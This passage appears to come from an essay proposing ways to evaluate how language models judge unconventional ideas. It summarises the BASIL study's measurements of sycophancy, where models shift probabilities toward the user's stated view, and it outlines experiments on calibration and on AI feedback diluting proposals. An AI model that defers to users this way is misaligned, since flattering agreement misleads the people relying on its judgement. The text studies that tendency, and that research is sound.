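An evaluation must also separate a model's opinion of an idea from its reaction to the person presenting it. This is difficult because other people's opinions are sometimes good evidence. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) asked models for a probability in three versions of the same question. One version gave no opinion, another added that a named third person believed in a particular outcome, and the last replaced that person with "I". If a model's probability shifts further for "I" than for the third person, the extra shift is probably sycophancy.

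They measured movement in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). GPT-4o mini moved by 0.40 towards a view when it was the user's, and by 0.32 when it was a third person's. About four-fifths of the movement that would have counted as sycophancy in a simpler test was therefore a response to anybody's opinion. Presenting the view as the user's own ("I") added about 0.08 for GPT-4o mini and 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5, enough to move a probability from 50% to about 52%. For the smallest version of Llama 3.2, it added 1.16, enough to move a probability from 50% to 76%.

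A second measure checks whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another under Bayes' rule. For example, a model might assign a claim a probability of 10%, and assign a piece of evidence a 60% chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 30% chance if it is false. After seeing the evidence, the model should assign the claim about 18%. If it assigns 30% after the user expresses belief in the claim, its error is 12 points.

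This measure needs no answer key, which makes it useful for claims nobody has tested, but it doesn't measure accuracy. A model that began by giving the engineer's theory a 90% probability and then updated correctly would have no error. The calculation also doesn't treat the opinion itself as evidence, so even a sensible response to an expert's opinion would count as an error. In models that reacted too weakly to evidence, sycophancy could reduce the error by accident.

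Atwell and colleagues also trained the small Llama model to be more consistent. One version of the training cut the extra effect of "I" from 1.16 to 0.12. But the model had hardly moved for a third person before training, and afterward it moved by 0.66, so part of the improvement came from deferring to everybody.

The models were small or are now old, and the questions were about how conversations would end, whether actions were moral and what different cultures find acceptable, not about scientific theories. For a theory, treating the user and a third person equally may even be too generous to the user. Nearly everyone who proposes a theory believes it, whether or not it is true, so the engineer's belief is almost no evidence for the theory. It would be better evidence if a physicist with no stake in the theory found it convincing.

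### A proposed test of judgement

Nobody appears to have tested all three parts of calibrated openness together. The experiment proposed here would do so using ideas that have no results yet, so that hindsight cannot contaminate the test.

Researchers would begin by collecting ideas that somebody is already about to test, such as registered clinical trials. Lee proposes a related experiment that would give models the information available at the start of 200 to 500 completed trials and ask how likely each trial was to succeed. Using trials that are still running would be safer. The researchers would take outcomes from the registry as well as from published papers, since failures often go unpublished. In a psychology comparison that Lee cites, 96% of ordinary papers reported positive results, versus 44% of papers that journals had promised to publish whatever the outcome.

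About ten specialists would judge each idea privately, and it would count as unconventional if most of them thought it was wrong or not worth pursuing. The researchers would match it with a conventional idea from the same field that faces a similar test of similar size. They could then check whether a model underrates unconventional ideas by comparing ideas that it gave the same chance of being correct. If 20% of the unconventional ideas given a 10% chance turned out to be correct, but only 10% of the conventional ones did, the model would be penalising ideas for being unconventional. A lower average score for unconventional ideas would not show this, because they will probably succeed less often.

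An editor would rewrite the descriptions in one plain style, removing boasts, apologies and signs of the author's background. A language model could help, but not one of the models under test, because AI reviewers have given higher scores to papers that a model reworded. People would then check that the rewritten descriptions kept every part of the argument.

The test would give each model several versions of each idea, each in a separate session. The versions would vary independently in the person credited with the idea (the user, a third person or nobody) and in the opinion attributed to specialists (most doubted it, most accepted it, or no mention of them).

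A good judge should barely react to the change in the user's belief but should give some weight to the change in the specialists' opinion. The results would show how much weight. If specialists doubted 80% of the ideas that failed and 40% of those that succeeded, their doubt would halve the odds that an idea is correct, so a model that would otherwise give it a 20% chance should go down to about 11%. A model that dropped to 2% would be deferring too much, and one that stayed at 20% would be ignoring useful evidence. The statements about specialists' opinion would have to be believable, because a model that already knew what specialists thought might disregard a false one.

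The models would answer all three questions about each idea. For the first, the researchers would calculate reliability and resolution, and count false approvals and false rejections at a threshold fixed in advance. For the second, experts would check whether the observation the model named could refute the claim. *SoundnessBench*, in which models judged research plans, covered part of this but did not require models to name such an observation. For the third, every model would receive the same cost and value, so that differing guesses about them could not cause a bad recommendation. The specialists would answer the same questions, as would two imaginary judges, one who assigns every idea the base rate and one who rejects every idea.

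A serious weakness of this design is that the collection would include only ideas somebody thought good enough to test, and so few like the engineer's. A funder could reduce this problem by paying for tests of a random sample of the proposals it had rejected. This would be expensive, but it would also show what share of rejected ideas are right, a figure missing from every list of vindicated papers. Ideas that take decades to settle, as continental drift did, would still be missing from the collection.

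### How many ideas would it take?

The number of correct ideas limits what such an experiment can show. If 2% of unconventional ideas are correct, a sample of 1,000 will include about 20 correct ones. A model that rejected 10 of these would have an estimated false rejection rate of 50%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 72%. Narrowing this range to 10 points either way would require about 96 correct ideas, or about 4,800 ideas in all. If only 0.5% of the ideas were correct, it would require more than 19,000.

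Recording a model's answers takes little effort, so researchers could do it for every idea before the results came in. Afterwards, experts could grade the proposed refutations for all the correct ideas and a random sample of the failures, without being told which were which. To measure calibration in that sample, researchers would have to give each failure extra weight to make up for the failures left out. Otherwise, a judge who correctly gave most ideas a 2% chance of being right would look far too pessimistic in a sample where half were correct.

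The comparison between the user and a third person needs no results, because the idea is the same in both versions. Researchers could run that part now, and a few hundred ideas would probably be enough.

### A proposed test of feedback

A second experiment would check whether AI advice removes what is unusual about a proposal. Before getting feedback, each author would write down the proposal's distinctive claim, the one specialists are most likely to dispute and without which the proposal would be pointless. Wegener's would have been that the continents move, rather than his suggestion that tides move them.

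The researchers would randomly assign each proposal to AI feedback, human feedback or no feedback, and each author would revise their proposal four times. Readers who did not know which group a proposal was in would judge whether the final version kept the original claim at full strength, weakened it or dropped it. The group without feedback is necessary because authors may tone down their own claims when they reread them. The group with human feedback would show whether AI feedback was any worse than the feedback authors already get.

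Several rounds are important because small losses in each round can add up. If 95% of distinctive claims survive each round, about 81% survive all four. If 80% survive each round, only about 41% survive all four.

The researchers would also need to test the claims to see what share of the correct and incorrect ones survived the feedback. If AI feedback removed 60% of the wrong claims and 10% of the correct ones, authors should welcome it. If it removed 40% of both, it would be pushing proposals towards the consensus without distinguishing correct claims from wrong ones.

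Detecting a fall in survival from 80% to 60% would take about 80 proposals in each group, or 240 in all. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) describes a much larger study of AI feedback at the ICLR conference, which covered more than 20,000 reviews and in which 27% of the reviewers who received AI feedback revised their reviews. But if only one distinctive claim in ten is correct, detecting the same fall among correct claims would take about 2,400 proposals. A first version could use machine learning ideas, which researchers can often test on benchmarks within days and which probably succeed more often than new theories of physics.
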